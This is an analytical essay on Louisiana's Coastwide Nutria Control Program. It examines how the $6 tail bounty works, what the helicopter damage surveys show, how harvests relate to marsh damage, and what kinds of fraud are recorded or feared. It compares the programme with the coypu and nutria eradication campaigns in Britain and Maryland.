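# Louisiana's nutria tail bounty and the problem of paying for proof of a kill

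## Why Louisiana pays for nutria tails, and how a tail becomes a payment

Since 2002, the Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries (LDWF) has run the Coastwide Nutria Control Program (CNCP), which pays registered trappers and hunters $6 for each nutria tail. Nutria are large South American rodents that strip the state's coastal marshes of vegetation. The payment is a bounty, meaning a fixed sum for each animal killed, though Louisiana officially calls it an incentive payment.

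Nobody from the state watches the animals die, so the programme needs a proof of kill, which is a body part or other token that the payer accepts as evidence that an animal is dead. The federal Invasive Species Advisory Committee's *Harvest Incentives* (2014) includes "satisfactory evidence" in its definition of a bounty. In Louisiana the evidence is a severed tail. The state's goal is healthy marsh, but it pays for tails as a proxy, something measurable that earns the reward in place of the goal itself. This relies on two assumptions, either of which can fail independently: that a tail represents a dead nutria, and that a dead nutria represents marsh that keeps its plants.

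### How nutria turn marsh into open water

Nutria, also called coypu, can weigh more than 6 kg. According to the Louisiana State University AgCenter's page *Nutria*, one animal eats 3 to 4 pounds of plants a day and can breed in any month, usually producing two or three litters a year, each with three to five young. Its only predators in the state are alligators and people.

Nutria dig for roots and underground stems and destroy ten times what they eat, according to *Coastwide Nutria Control Program* (Manuel, 2026), a slide deck by the furbearer biologist at the Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries. They typically stay in one spot until it is bare. The soil there is organic and fragile, and once the plants are gone, the tide scours it away and the surface drops. According to the department's *Nutria*, the spot becomes open water unless plants return quickly, and grazed roots make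 quick regrowth less likely. *Nutria Control in Louisiana* (Mach, 2002) reports that the state had already lost new plantings to nutria, and that fencing the animals out raised costs dramatically. Storms and other physical forces also wear away this coast, so nutria account for only part of its losses.

Farmers brought nutria to Louisiana in the 1930s for their fur, and some animals escaped while others were released deliberately. Genesis Laboratories (2002), a Colorado firm that studied the problem for the state, estimated that the wild population reached 20 million within 20 years. By the mid-1950s nutria fur had little value, and the animals were damaging rice and sugarcane. In 1958 the state legislature created a bounty of $0.25 per nutria in 16 southern parishes (Louisiana's counties) but never appropriated any money for it.

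Ted O'Neil, who headed LDWF's fur division, thought the only solution was to find buyers for the pelts, and his approach won. *Nutria Harvest and Distribution 2024-2025* (Manuel, 2025) traces the market that followed. By 1962 the German fur trade was using more than a million Louisiana pelts a year, and in 1976, the best year, trappers sold 1.8 million pelts for $15.7 million. The average price then fell from $8.19 in 1980-81 to $2.64 two seasons later, because farmed fur had glutted the market and fashions had changed. Russian buyers briefly revived the trade in the late 1990s, until the rouble crashed. In 1999-2000 trappers took only 20,110 nutria.

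While the fur market was strong, LDWF had no reports of nutria damaging wetlands. Complaints began in 1987, and a 1999 aerial survey led to an estimate of nearly 105,000 damaged acres. The timing fits the view that trappers had been protecting the marsh, but how they did so is less clear. Mach inferred from 18 years of steady harvests that the population was stable and that trapping had little effect on it statewide. He also reported a belief that numbers had fallen much lower by about 2001, perhaps partly because of drought. The longer Genesis Laboratories report instead describes a dramatic increase after trapping nearly stopped. These were estimates and inferences, and the fur records are a much more reliable measure of what trappers sold than of how many nutria remained.

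### Why the state chose a bounty

The obvious solution was to replace the lost demand for fur with public payments. In *Coastwide Nutria Control Program*, the state's ecological review of the plan, Balkum (2002) found a correlation of 0.851 between the average pelt price and the number of pelts sold each season from 1955-56 to 2000-01. At the time of the review, a pelt sold for about $2.18. A $4 bounty would raise the value of a nutria to about $6, which Balkum expected to produce the target harvest of 400,000 a year.

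The same review, however, reported that an average price of $5.27 in 2001 dollars brought in about 915,000 pelts a year in the mid-1980s, while $5.08 brought in about 343,000 in the two good seasons of the late 1990s. The harvest was much smaller at a similar price, plausibly because many trappers had moved to other work. The correlation also bears only on whether higher prices mean more dead nutria, and Balkum listed the effect of 400,000 kills on the wetlands as an open question.

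Genesis Laboratories compared the bounty with the alternatives, and Mach, who worked there, published the ranking. It took into account cost, feasibility and the chance of success:

- The bounty came first, at no more than $2 million a year.
- Poison came second. Zinc phosphide, the one rodenticide registered for nutria, could kill more than 95% of them at suitable sites, but it needed repeated baiting and endangered other animals. Mach put the cost at $4 million a year for limited areas alone.
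- Salaried trappers with a bonus for eradication came third. Mach thought this could work where the trapping area was concentrated enough.
- Ordinary trapping and hunting came fourth and fifth. They cost the government nothing, but preparing a pelt for sale cost $5, more than twice what it would fetch.

Mach left contraceptives and repellents unranked because neither was ready for use.

The bounty's main advantage was that it was easy to start, with none of the up-front costs of other methods and no large environmental or regulatory hurdles. The state could also cap its spending. Paying $4 each for 400,000 tails came to $1.6 million, within an annual budget of $2 million. Landowners liked the idea, as did the board of a hunting association that Mach consulted. The ranking should carry less weight than one from a neutral comparison, because the Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries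 had already asked for federal money for a bounty when Genesis Laboratories reported, and the department's *Nutria Fact Sheet* describes the study as confirming the method the department advocated.

Mach described the bounty as a way to reduce damage to an acceptable level while keeping whatever benefits nutria provide. One benefit is food for alligators, which support a state pelt industry that Mach valued at about $12 million a year. The programme was never meant to eradicate nutria, so it has no end point, and Mach expected their numbers to rebound if the state gave up early.

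He also warned, drawing on the British researchers Morris Gosling and Simon Baker, that a bounty gives each nutria an economic value, so trappers might foster the animals to protect their income. He added that trappers would seldom clear an area completely, because they would move on to denser populations where the same effort earned more.

Unlike the first of these, the second can happen without anyone working against the programme. As nutria get scarcer in one place, each takes longer to find while the payment stays the same, so sensible trappers move on. The Invasive Species Advisory Committee advises managers to plan for this by raising the bounty or adding other methods of control. Balkum's review repeated the warning about husbandry but left out the one about moving on, which seems the wrong choice if trappers are more likely to move on than to breed nutria for profit. Manuel's 2026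 slides do list the difficulty of targeting problem locations and managing fraud among the bounty's drawbacks.

Mach also thought the state might have to assure trappers that the programme would last, or they would not commit to it. This advice is in tension with his first warning, because a trapper who expects the bounty to continue for years has more reason to want nutria to remain.

### Paying trappers to finish the job

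Britain had dealt differently with nutria, which are called coypus there. They had escaped from fur farms into the wetlands of East Anglia, and a first eradication campaign in the 1960s failed. Trappers worked inward from the edges while coypus bred in the best habitat at the centre and spread back out behind them.

Planners designed a second campaign, which began in 1981, around the trappers' incentives. WISEArchive's *A life with introduced animals*, an interview with Baker, a former deputy head of the government's Coypu Research Laboratory, explains that trappers who succeeded early would put themselves out of a job. The campaign employed 24 trappers on salaries for up to ten years. If they eradicated coypus within six years, each would receive a bonus of three years' pay. After that, the bonus would shrink daily, reaching zero at ten years.

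Each year of delay after the sixth earned a trapper another year's salary but cost three-quarters of a year's salary in lost bonus, so the trapper was in effect working for a quarter of normal pay. That left only a small incentive to prolong the work. The incentive was stronger before the sixth year, because finishing in year four paid no larger bonus than finishing in year six.

The last viable population died out in April 1987, a few weeks past the six-year mark, and the trappers earned almost the full bonus. Baker calls the timing a coincidence. The trappers could hardly have timed it precisely, since everyone learned only afterward when the population had died out. Britain kept trapping until January 1989, when it declared success, and laboratory staff caught one last old male that December. The campaign removed about 34,000 animals, helped by several cold winters.

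Trappers can bring tails to a collection station to prove kills, but paying them for eradication requires evidence that no coypus remain. Laboratory staff, who were independent of the trappers, looked for this evidence by floating small rafts of carrots throughout East Anglia and checking them for droppings and tooth marks. Gosling, who directed the laboratory, later proposed a similar arrangement for regional programmes in the United States. Mach reports that trappers would receive a salary during a ten-year campaign and a bonus of three times that salary if they succeeded within six years. The bonus would shrink after that, and there would be no money after year ten. An area would count as clear only if an independent team found no trace of nutria for a year and then during six more months of monitoring.

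British ministers considered a bounty and rejected it. In November 1982, the agriculture minister Peggy Fenner told Parliament that experience with squirrels and foxes in the 1950s suggested a bounty would do little to help eradication and would not be cost-effective (Hansard, 1982). She added that it could encourage people to use methods that were not recommended.

Around Chesapeake Bay, Maryland and federal agencies also relied on salaried trappers. Bounties are illegal in Maryland. Starting in 2002, the trappers worked systematically with traps, guns and trained dogs, and put more effort into detection as nutria became scarce. DCist reports that 70 employees covered 250,000 acres over two decades and killed about 14,000 nutria. They removed the last known one in May 2015, according to Chesapeake Bay Magazine, but officials announced eradication only in 2022, after a long search for stragglers.

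These campaigns show that paying for eradication can work, but they are much weaker evidence that Louisiana should have done the same. Louisiana's winters are mild, and its coastal marsh covers 3.5 million acres, 14 times the area searched around the Chesapeake, much of it accessible only by boat. The marsh is not much larger than the infested area in Britain, at about 5,500 square miles compared with 4,500. Mach gave Louisiana's infested area as 43,556 square miles, but that is close to the land area of the entire state, so it is misleading to call the area ten times Britain's. The number of animals is a better reason for caution, since Britain began with some 6,000 adults and Louisiana wanted to kill 400,000 nutria every year.

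The difference in aims matters at least as much. Britain could pay a bonus for eradication because that was its goal, whereas Louisiana wanted to keep some nutria indefinitely and so had no reason to reward removing the last one. Mach saw a place for bonuses in limited areas, particularly once another method had thinned the population or split it into isolated groups. By April 2026 Manuel was listing work with the US Fish and Wildlife Service's nutria eradication programme among the CNCP's current plans, so Louisiana may yet combine the two approaches.

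### From a dead nutria to a cheque

A trapper who shoots a nutria in a leased marsh in January 2026 will have begun the process of getting paid months earlier, by applying to the Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries. The department's *Coastwide Nutria Control Program Application Form* for the 2025-26 season requires a Louisiana trapping licence and the signature of the landowner or land manager. First-time applicants must also supply a tax form, a map outlining the property, and either a property tax receipt or a trapping lease that identifies the land. Department employees may not take part. Once the department approves the application, it posts the trapper a registration card, which the trapper must carry while hunting and when delivering tails.

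The kill counts only if it happens on the registered property, between November 20 and March 31, and south of a boundary that follows Interstates 10 and 12 across the state. The trapper may use a trap, a rifle or a shotgun with steel shot, and must then ice, freeze or salt the tail. The trapper can sell the carcass, but if it is left behind, it must be buried, hidden under vegetation or sunk so that birds such as bald eagles don't feed on it. Balkum's calculation had included both the bounty and the pelt price, but in 2024-25 participants disposed of about 99% of the carcasses.

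Next the trapper takes the tail to a collection station, a 16-foot trailer with a freezer, a sorting table and a desk. Staff from Coastal Environments Inc., a contractor, accept only whole tails more than 7 inches long. They count the tails one by one, so the trapper can't bring them frozen together in a block. The whole-tail rule stops anyone from cutting one tail in two and collecting twice.

Manuel's 2025 report describes the rest of the procedure in the 2024-25 season. One employee counts the tails, agrees on the number with the trapper, and bags them under the trapper's registration number. Another fills out a voucher on a tablet, asking how and where the trapper killed the animals and what happened to the carcasses. The trapper signs the voucher and points out the harvest location on a detailed map of the lease, and the employee marks that location with a polygon. LDWF staff audit collected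 tails at random to check the counts and payments.

A tail already counted toward a $6 payment looks like any other, so the contractor has to get rid of it. At least once a week an employee drives the tails to a waste facility in Sorrento, Louisiana, where guards weigh the vehicle on the way in and out to get the weight of the load. A facility employee supervises as the tails go into a biohazard pit, and LDWF gets a copy of the receipt. The contractor also checks the vouchers and sends LDWF a weekly report and bill. LDWF pays the contractor, which posts the trapper a cheque. Under the 2025-26 rules, no participant may collect a cheque in person.

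The program checks the number of tails much more tightly than where the nutria came from. Two people agree on the count, auditors may check it, and a weighbridge records the load. For the location, the contractor relies mainly on what the trapper says, because a severed tail doesn't show where the animal lived.

The procedure may change under a new contract. Coastal Environments has held the contract since the first season and last won it in 2020, for three years with an option for two more. GovernmentContracts' *Design and Operate a Coastwide Nutria Control Program for LDWF* (2025) shows that the state invited new bids on December 17, 2025, with a deadline of February 3, 2026. The public notice contains no terms. Manuel's slides from April 2026 still list Coastal Environments and show no change at the stations. It is unclear who won the bidding or whether the 2026-27 season will work differently.

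The money comes from the Coastal Wetlands Planning, Protection and Restoration Act, a federal law that funds coastal restoration, and reaches the programme through the US Natural Resources Conservation Service and Louisiana's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority. Under the Louisiana Administrative Code's *Coastwide Nutria Control Program*, the task force that administers the act sets the rate, which was $4 a tail at first. According to Manuel's 2025 report, the rate rose to $5 in the 2006-07 season, but LDWF's published totals for 2005-06 already work out at exactly $5 a tail ($844,215 for 168,843 tails). The rate has been $6 since the 2019-20 season. Both increases were meant to encourage participation, and neither tied the payment to the condition of the marsh. Farmland and developed property inside the boundary supplied about 8% of the tails in 2024-25, and those tails earned the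 same $6 as tails from badly grazed marsh.

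## What the bounty bought: tails collected and marsh damaged

LDWF pays for tails, but every spring it also surveys the marsh by helicopter to estimate herbivory damage, the area that feeding nutria have stripped of vegetation. This estimate reflects the state's real goal much more closely than the tail count does. Nobody's pay depends on it, so trappers have no reason to distort it. The department has more of a stake in the result, since it runs both the survey and the bounty and cites the survey as evidence that the bounty works.

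### Counting damage from the air

Manuel describes the 2025 helicopter survey, which took eight days of flying between March 31 and April 16. The crew followed 155 north-south lines, covering 2,355 miles, from the edge of the swamps to the start of the salt marsh. Two observers looked out of opposite sides, and each could see about a quarter of a mile. When they spotted damage, the helicopter landed. The crew then traced the site's outline by GPS, rated how much soil was bare, judged the age of the damage and the chance of recovery, and counted the nutria in view. They also revisited the sites on the previous year's list.

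The lines are 1.87 miles apart and the observers see a strip half a mile wide, so they cover a little over a quarter of the marsh. Marx, Mouton and Linscombe (2003), in *Nutria Harvest Distribution 2002-2003*, explain that the department's multiplier is the distance between lines divided by the width of the strip, or roughly 3.75. Multiplying the observed acres by this number gives the extrapolated acres, the estimate for the whole coast. In 2025 the observers found 1,028 damaged acres at 22 sites, so the coastwide estimate was 3,854.

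The multiplier is more reliable when observers find many sites, as they did in 1998, when they found 170. In 2025, two sites accounted for 46% of the observed acres. The larger, at 245 acres, added 919 acres to the coastwide estimate because it lay beside a flight line. If it had lain between two flight lines, observers would have missed it and it would have added nothing. Manuel gives no margin of error.

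The survey leaves out salt marsh, because few nutria live there, and swamp, farmland and developed land, because observers can't reliably identify nutria damage there from the air. In the marsh they do survey, they record only obvious damage and ignore patches smaller than an acre, so Manuel thinks the total is probably too low. A consistent undercount wouldn't matter much for the trend, but the method has changed a little. In 2003 the crew flew in May and early June, at 300 to 400 feet and about 60 miles an hour. In 2025 it flew earlier in the growing season, lower and about 20 miles an hour faster. These changes could affect a comparison between years with similar damage, but they are unlikely to explain a 95% fall.

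The estimate mostly measures old damage that has not healed. Of the 1,028 acres in 2025, the observers classed 840 as old and not recovering, and only 9 as damage then under way. Nutria may still be keeping the plants from growing back, since the observers counted about 400 of them at the 22 sites, including 93 at one.

Damaged marsh drops out of the count either when its plants grow back or when it turns into open water. Observed damage fell by 451 acres between 2024 and 2025, but 128 of those acres, more than a quarter, had become open water, which is the loss the programme exists to prevent. At five sites, including the largest, conversion to open water accounted for the entire reduction.

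*Nutria Harvest Distribution 2013-2014*, an earlier annual report, estimates by extrapolation that nutria damage had turned about 26,273 acres of marsh to open water since 2001. Estimated damage fell by about 79,000 acres between 2001 and 2014, so as much as a third of that decline may have been marsh that disappeared rather than recovered.

### Seven million tails

The table pairs each survey with the trapping season that ended just before it. The first two harvest figures are for pelts sold, and the rest are for tails.

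| Survey year | Nutria taken in the preceding season | Extrapolated damaged acres |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1999 | 114,646 | 102,585 |
| 2002 | 24,683 | 79,444 |
| 2003 | 308,160 | 82,080 |
| 2010 | 445,963 | 8,475 |
| 2018 | 170,471 | 16,424 |
| 2022 | 203,824 | 4,682 |
| 2025 | 357,015 | 3,854 |

Over the 23 seasons to spring 2025, participants turned in 7,082,479 tails, or about 308,000 a season. They reached the goal of 400,000 only twice, in 2009-10 and 2023-24. For 2025-26, Manuel reported 235,220 tails from 170 active participants as of April 2026, about a third fewer than the season before. Neither a final total nor the result of a 2026 survey appears to be public.

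The 2025 annual report puts total payments at $42.5 million, which is too high because it applies the current $6 rate to every tail, including the millions for which the state paid $4 or $5. The yearly payments in the same report add up to about $36.1 million, an average of $5.10 a tail.

That leaves out the contractor's fees, the helicopter and the department's staff, and there appears to be no public figure for administration alone. The Louisiana Coastal Wetlands Conservation and Restoration Task Force's fact sheet *Coastwide Nutria Control Program (LA-03b)* (2010) lists $58 million in approved funds and an estimated total cost of $124 million. Neither figure is a record of spending, so subtracting the tail payments from either wouldn't give the overhead.

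*Louisiana Coastwide Nutria Control Program* (Normand 2016), a slide deck from the department, calls the programme cost-effective. Checking that would require knowing the full cost and how much marsh would have been lost without the bounty. The programme's project page, *Coastwide Nutria Control Program (LA-03b)*, gives a figure of 14,963 acres protected, but this is a planning estimate. If it is right, the tail payments so far come to about $2,400 per acre.

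### How much the bounty raised the harvest

The harvest rose more than twelvefold in the bounty's first season, from 24,683 to 308,160. Some of the increase could come from fraud or from the switch from counting pelts sold to counting tails, but neither plausibly explains most of it. The pelt market had not recovered, so the bounty is the most likely reason trappers returned to the marsh.

Dedah, Kazmierczak and Keithly (2010), in *The Role of Bounties and Human Behavior on Louisiana Nutria Harvests*, tried to estimate how strongly trappers respond to money. They used 45 years of data, from 1960 to 2004, and fitted this equation:

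ln(H) = −4.79 + 2.58 ln(P) − 0.179P + 0.113U − 0.017A + 0.0025F + 0.558C

H is the number of nutria taken per hectare of coastal wetland. P is what a trapper received for each animal, which is the pelt price plus any bounty, adjusted for inflation. U is the local unemployment rate, a proxy for the wages a trapper gives up by not doing other work, which are lower when jobs are scarce. A is the number of alligator nests in thousands, F measures how severe the winter was, and C equals 1 in the three bounty seasons and 0 before them.

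Price appears twice in the equation because the researchers expected the harvest to rise with price and eventually fall. Trappers compete for animals that none of them controls, so at a high enough price they take nutria faster than the population can replace them, and later harvests shrink. According to the equation, the harvest starts to fall above about $14.40 an animal in 2000 dollars, and the population could sustain a harvest of at most 1.27 million a year. Because nutria are a pest, going past that point is progress, though it would be a failure in a fishery. A falling tail count can therefore mean either that trappers have lost interest or that they are running out of nutria.

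At average values, a 1% rise in price went with a 1.34% rise in the harvest. Dedah and colleagues then predicted the harvest at different bounties, holding everything else at 2004 levels:

- At $4 they predicted 288,000 nutria a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 171,000 to 458,000.
- At $5 they predicted 392,000, with an interval of 235,000 to 620,000.
- At $6 they predicted 531,000, with an interval of 318,000 to 841,000.

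The $4 prediction is a weak test because the data behind it included the three seasons at that rate. The $5 prediction did well for a decade, with the harvest averaging about 362,000 in the first ten seasons at $5. The harvest then fell to 170,471 in 2017-18 with no change in the rate. In the six seasons at $6 it has averaged about 290,000, below the bottom of the predicted range. Inflation explains part of the shortfall, since $6 in 2019 bought less than $6 in 2004. Manuel also points to the weather, the number of hunters and the loss of marsh they can reach.

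The equation accounts for 95% of the variation in the harvest, but nearly all of that variation comes from the fur-trade years. Only three of the 45 seasons had a bounty, and in those trappers took about 75% more nutria than the price alone would predict. Dedah and colleagues attribute this to the programme allowing guns. Another likely reason is that trappers can cut off a tail in seconds but have to skin an animal and prepare the pelt to sell its fur, so $4 for a tail is worth more to them than $4 for a pelt. Three seasons are too few to separate the two explanations.

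### Whether more kills meant less damage

Normand credits the bounty with the fall in damage, as does *Nutria (Myocastor coypus)*, a short American Scientist account that uses the department's data. The timing supports this. The first survey after the bounty began showed slightly more damage than the one before, but LDWF had predicted that a noticeable reduction would take three or four years of sustained harvests. Damage then fell by 90% between 2003 and 2010, while trappers took more than 300,000 nutria in most seasons.

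The rise in damage in 2018 is better evidence, because it came after trapping had slackened for two seasons. Estimated damage nearly tripled in a year, from 5,866 acres to 16,424. The area that observers classed as still being damaged rose from 740 observed acres to 2,606, so the increase was not just old damage they had previously missed.

But two later seasons with similar harvests had a different result. Trappers took 216,052 and then 170,471 nutria before the 2018 relapse. In 2021-22 and 2022-23 they took 203,824 and 221,404, and estimated damage stayed below 5,000 acres. They took 401,312 the next season, so a scarcity of nutria probably doesn't explain the small harvests and limited damage.

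Hurricane Katrina disrupted trapping in 2005-06, and the harvest of 168,843 nutria was the smallest under the bounty. Observed damage still fell by 13% in the 2006 survey, excluding marsh that had become open water. If trapping were the main control on damage, it should have risen. The storm may also have killed or scattered nutria.

Damage was also falling before the bounty existed. It dropped by 23% between 1999 and 2002, when trappers were taking fewer than 30,000 nutria a year. Something other than trapping, possibly the drought that Mach mentioned, was reducing it and might have continued to do so after the bounty began. Planners had expected that removing 400,000 nutria a year for five years would cut the damaged area by 25 to 49%. In the first five seasons, trappers took an average of fewer than 300,000 a season, and damage fell by 56%. Either trapping worked better than the planners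 expected or something else also reduced the damage.

Across all 23 seasons, estimated damage fell about as often after large harvests as after smaller ones. It fell after 10 of the 15 seasons in which trappers turned in more than 300,000 tails, and after 5 of the 8 in which they turned in fewer. This test is crude because it ignores the size of each change and any delayed effects, and the two largest falls did follow big harvests. Still, one season's tail count is a poor guide to whether the next survey will find less damage.

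The harvest depends on much more than trappers' efforts to protect the marsh. Manuel attributes the large harvest of 2023-24 mainly to drought. Salt water pushed inland, nutria crowded along the banks where fresh water remained, and thin vegetation made them easy to see. Crabbing was also poor, so some commercial crabbers took up nutria hunting. The state paid a record $2.4 million, and estimated damage rose by 17%.

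The whole coast became eligible for the bounty at once, which left no ineligible area to compare it with. After the first season the marsh looked healthier, and the share of damaged acres that Marx and colleagues rated moderate or severe had fallen from 78% to 60%. But they found no difference in severity between places where people had trapped and places where they had not, and concluded that they could not attribute the improvement to the programme. One season was probably too soon to expect a difference.

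The bounty probably reduced the damage, especially between 2003 and 2010, when harvests were large every year. It would be surprising if killing more than two million large herbivores had no effect on the plants they eat. How much of the decline the bounty caused is much less certain, and the department's data don't allow a good estimate.

### Where trappers take tails and where the damage is

In 2025 Terrebonne Parish had 93% of the observed damage but supplied under 10% of the tails in the 2024-25 season. Plaquemines Parish supplied 29% and St. Tammany 13%, and observers found no nutria damage in either. All 22 damaged sites were in fresh marsh, which produced 26% of the tails. Another third came from swamp, salt marsh, farmland and developed land, none of which the survey covers. The survey excludes salt marsh because it has so few nutria, yet salt marsh yielded almost three times as many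 tails as brackish marsh.

The mismatch has grown. Terrebonne supplied 30% of the tails in the first season and 36% in 2012-13. Its harvest has since fallen from 138,305 to 33,939, although observers still see many nutria there. Trappers may have moved on to easier hunting, as Mach warned they would, but Manuel also reports that the areas with the most nutria remain hard to reach. A few people's choices also matter a great deal. Two participants supplied about 30% of the tails in 2024-25, and one of them turned in 63,118, worth $378,708.

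Even in the first season, trappers reported taking only 28% of tails from sites that the 2002 survey had identified as damaged. Just over half came from townships with no visible damage at all. (A township is a square of 23,040 acres, so trappers in the same township as a damaged site could still have been miles from it.) The department responded by asking for better maps and contacting landowners in damaged areas where trappers had taken few nutria, but it did not offer more money for tails from those areas.

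A more favourable reading of the same figures is that trapping prevented damage in the parishes with many tails and no damage. Marx and colleagues took this view of the kills outside damaged areas, calling them "undoubtedly beneficial". They cited experiments with exclosures, fenced plots that keep nutria out, which showed that the animals had affected the vegetation even where no damage was visible.

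Plaquemines shows how hard it is to choose between these readings. Observers found 2,540 damaged acres there in 2003 and none in 2025, and trappers have taken hundreds of thousands of nutria from the parish. But the damage disappeared from the survey between 2006 and 2007, just after two seasons in which trappers took fewer than 8,000 nutria there in total. By 2006, Katrina had probably turned most of the damaged marsh in Plaquemines and neighbouring St. Bernard into open water. A drop caused by the storm can't be credited to trapping, though trapping may well have helped prevent new damage since.

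The swamps pose a similar problem because observers can't assess them from the air. The problem may get worse, since Manuel expects more nutria to move into the swamps as the open marsh degrades. Trappers already take about a fifth of their tails there, and those kills may be protecting important vegetation. But if nutria left the marsh for the swamp, they could do just as much harm there while the official damage estimate fell.

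## Cheating, recorded and feared, and the comparison with the cobra effect

The harvest figures are based on the assumption that every tail is genuine, but LDWF knows that some may be false. Manuel's 2026 slides list "difficult to manage fraud" and a need for intense oversight among the bounty's drawbacks. The department does not appear to have published a fraud rate or the results of its random audits. The few public cases, which came to light through a social media video and a night patrol, show that people break the rules but do not show how often.

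Other bounties give reason to suspect cheating. Hassall & Associates' *Economic Evaluation of the Role of Bounties in Vertebrate Pest Management* (1998), a review for the Australian government, found well-documented abuse around the world. In 1969 South Australia raised its payment for a dingo scalp from $2 to $6, and the number of scalps rose from 2,865 that year to 19,382 the next. When the state cut the payment to $4 in 1971, people brought in fewer than 2,000, fewer than they had for $2. The totals alone can't show whether hunters worked harder for $6 and then ran short of dingoes, or whether they hoarded scalps or brought them from elsewhere.

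### When a false tail pays

A trapper who is choosing between an honest tail and a false one gains by cheating if

c + pL < h

Here c is the cost of getting a false tail, p is the chance of being caught, L is the loss if caught, divided by the number of false tails, and h is the cost of an honest tail, including fuel, ammunition and time. A trapper who adds false tails to a full season of honest ones compares their cost with the $6 payment instead.

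Breaking the programme's rules carries a fine of $100 to $350 and up to 60 days in jail, according to OutdoorHub's *Louisiana Man Cited with Multiple Night Hunting Violations*. Losing a place in the programme could cost much more. In 2024-25 the average active participant turned in 1,587 tails, worth $9,522. If someone with that income had a 10% chance of being caught, and would then pay the maximum fine and lose a season's payments, the expected loss would be $987. For someone who turned in 100 false tails, that is $9.87 per tail, more than the $6 the state pays, but for someone who turned in 1,000 it is only 99 cents per tail.

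The 10% is only an illustration, and turning in more false tails would probably raise the risk of being caught. But a fixed penalty deters large frauds less than small ones, unless auditors look harder at large deliveries.

The condition also changes as nutria become scarce. Each honest tail then takes longer to get, so h rises, while a false tail may cost no more than before. Raising the bounty would keep honest trappers working, but it would also make more kinds of cheating profitable.

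### Cutting tails off live nutria

Station staff see only the tail, so a fresh, whole tail cut from a living nutria would pass their inspection. The clearest public case of cheating involved cutting tails this way. According to the Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries' *Agents Arrest Man for Wildlife Violations in St. Mary Parish* (2023), agents learned on February 6, 2023 of a video in which a man hooked a nutria with a gaff, cut off its tail and released it, injured but alive. They found several more videos, including footage of him teaching a juvenile to do the same. The next day they arrested him and seized his phone and programme card.

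The charges included aggravated cruelty to animals and illegally taking nutria, but not fraud. The cruelty charge carries a fine of $5,000 to $25,000 and up to ten years in jail. There appears to be no public report of how the case ended, so the charges remain allegations.

Accounts differ on the man's motive. A department spokesman told Louisiana Radio Network that the man had received some money for the tails and was in essence cheating the bounty. KPEL's *Louisiana Man Arrested After Cutting Tails Off of Live Nutria*, citing The Advocate, reported that it was unclear why he had not killed the animals. The Associated Press's *Louisiana man allegedly cut tails off live rodents in videos* gave no motive. He was paid for the tails, but he would have received the same money if he had killed the nutria.

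Once a trapper has caught a nutria, killing it takes almost no extra effort. The tail won't grow back, so a trapper who cuts it off and releases the animal gains only if it breeds and he later collects its young. Nutria breed fast enough for this. They can start at six months old and bear as many as 13 young at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rodent Infestation Antidote*.

The difficulty is catching the young before alligators or other hunters do. Suppose half of the released animals are females that survive the wound, and each adds four young that live until the next season. If the trapper catches a tenth of these young, each release brings in 0.2 extra tails on average, worth $1.20 before hunting costs. A trapper with sole use of a large, isolated marsh might catch half of them, which would bring in $6 per release. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why releasing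 a nutria makes little sense for a trapper who shares the marsh.

Cutting off a nutria's tail and releasing the animal alive is also impractical for most participants, who shoot their nutria. In 2015-16, by the Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries' count, participants took 65% of the harvest with rifles and 8% with shotguns. Only 26% came from traps, which make live release much easier.

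### Breeding nutria for the bounty

Mach had warned that trappers might foster nutria to protect their income. Hassall & Associates explain that the incentive to do this depends on how much of the damage a person bears. If each pest animal does $10 of damage to a landholder, a $4 bounty gives him no reason to want more of them. But someone who bears less than $4 of the damage gains from each extra animal. In Louisiana the trapper often hunts on someone else's land, so much of the loss falls on the landowner and the state.

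Breeding nutria for the bounty is profitable only if raising one costs less than the bounty pays. Unintended Consequences' *The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)* suggests preventing breeding by paying less than the cost of raising an animal. There seems to be no published cost for raising nutria for their tails, so the following figures are illustrative.

If a young nutria takes 100 days to grow a tail longer than the required 7 inches, a $6 bounty leaves 6 cents a day for food, pens, labour and the risk of being caught. Half a pound of dry feed a day at 20 cents a pound would cost 10 cents. A breeder could gather marsh plants for free, but half an hour's work per animal at $12 an hour would use up the whole $6. Breeding nutria for the bounty therefore looks unprofitable at the current rate, and there appears to be no public record of anyone in Louisiana doing it.

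Sparing wild nutria is much cheaper than raising them in captivity. A trapper who leaves some breeding females in the marsh in March gives up $6 for each, but has no animals to feed or house and breaks no rule. Nobody would notice, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

### Tails from the wrong place or season, and tails counted twice

To turn in tails from outside the registered property, a participant only has to lie about their origin and perhaps drive farther. The animals are dead, as claimed, and their tails don't show where they were killed. The landowner's signature on the application offers limited protection, because it gives permission to hunt but doesn't confirm where each nutria came from.

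Hassall & Associates describe a similar weakness in a feral pig bounty that sugar researchers ran in Queensland until 1986. Claimants had to bring a signed letter from the landholder confirming that the pig came from the property. When the payment doubled from $2 to $4, claims rose from 175 to more than 300 a year, and an official at the research bureau believed that over half of the pigs came from outside the area. One official's belief about a small scheme is weak evidence of the likely rate of cheating in Louisiana, but it does show that a landholder's letter may be poor proof of where an animal was killed.

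No case of a Louisiana trapper lying about where nutria were killed appears to be public. The harm would depend on where the animals came from. A kill on a neighbour's lease still removes an animal from the coastal marsh, but a kill north of the programme's boundary does nothing for the coast. Either false report would also distort the department's harvest maps, which could explain some of the apparent mismatch between where trappers take tails and where observers find damage.

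The season is also hard to enforce, because the Louisiana Administrative Code lets participants bring in frozen or salted tails. Someone could kill a nutria in October, freeze the tail and present it in late November. The marsh would still have one fewer nutria, but the state would be paying for a kill that its rules exclude.

OutdoorHub describes a citation for a smaller breach. One December night, agents on patrol near Lafitte heard gunshots and watched the marsh for several hours. They then stopped a man carrying a rifle, two rabbits, a raccoon and 83 nutria tails. He was a registered assistant in the programme, but he was hunting after legal hours and without the participant he assisted. At $6 each, the tails would have been worth $498. Nothing in the account suggests that they were fake.

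Louisiana now allows night hunting for nutria under certain conditions. The department requires participants to carry the landowner's written permission when hunting at night in March. Those who break this rule face indefinite suspension, which for a busy hunter would be much worse than a $350 fine.

Submitting a tail twice is harder, because staff keep it after the first count and later destroy it under supervision. A trapper would need to steal it back or get help from an employee. An employee could also record more tails than the trapper delivered, which is one reason for the department to audit its contractor's counts as well as the trappers. No case of either kind appears to be public.

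### One participant, 63,118 tails

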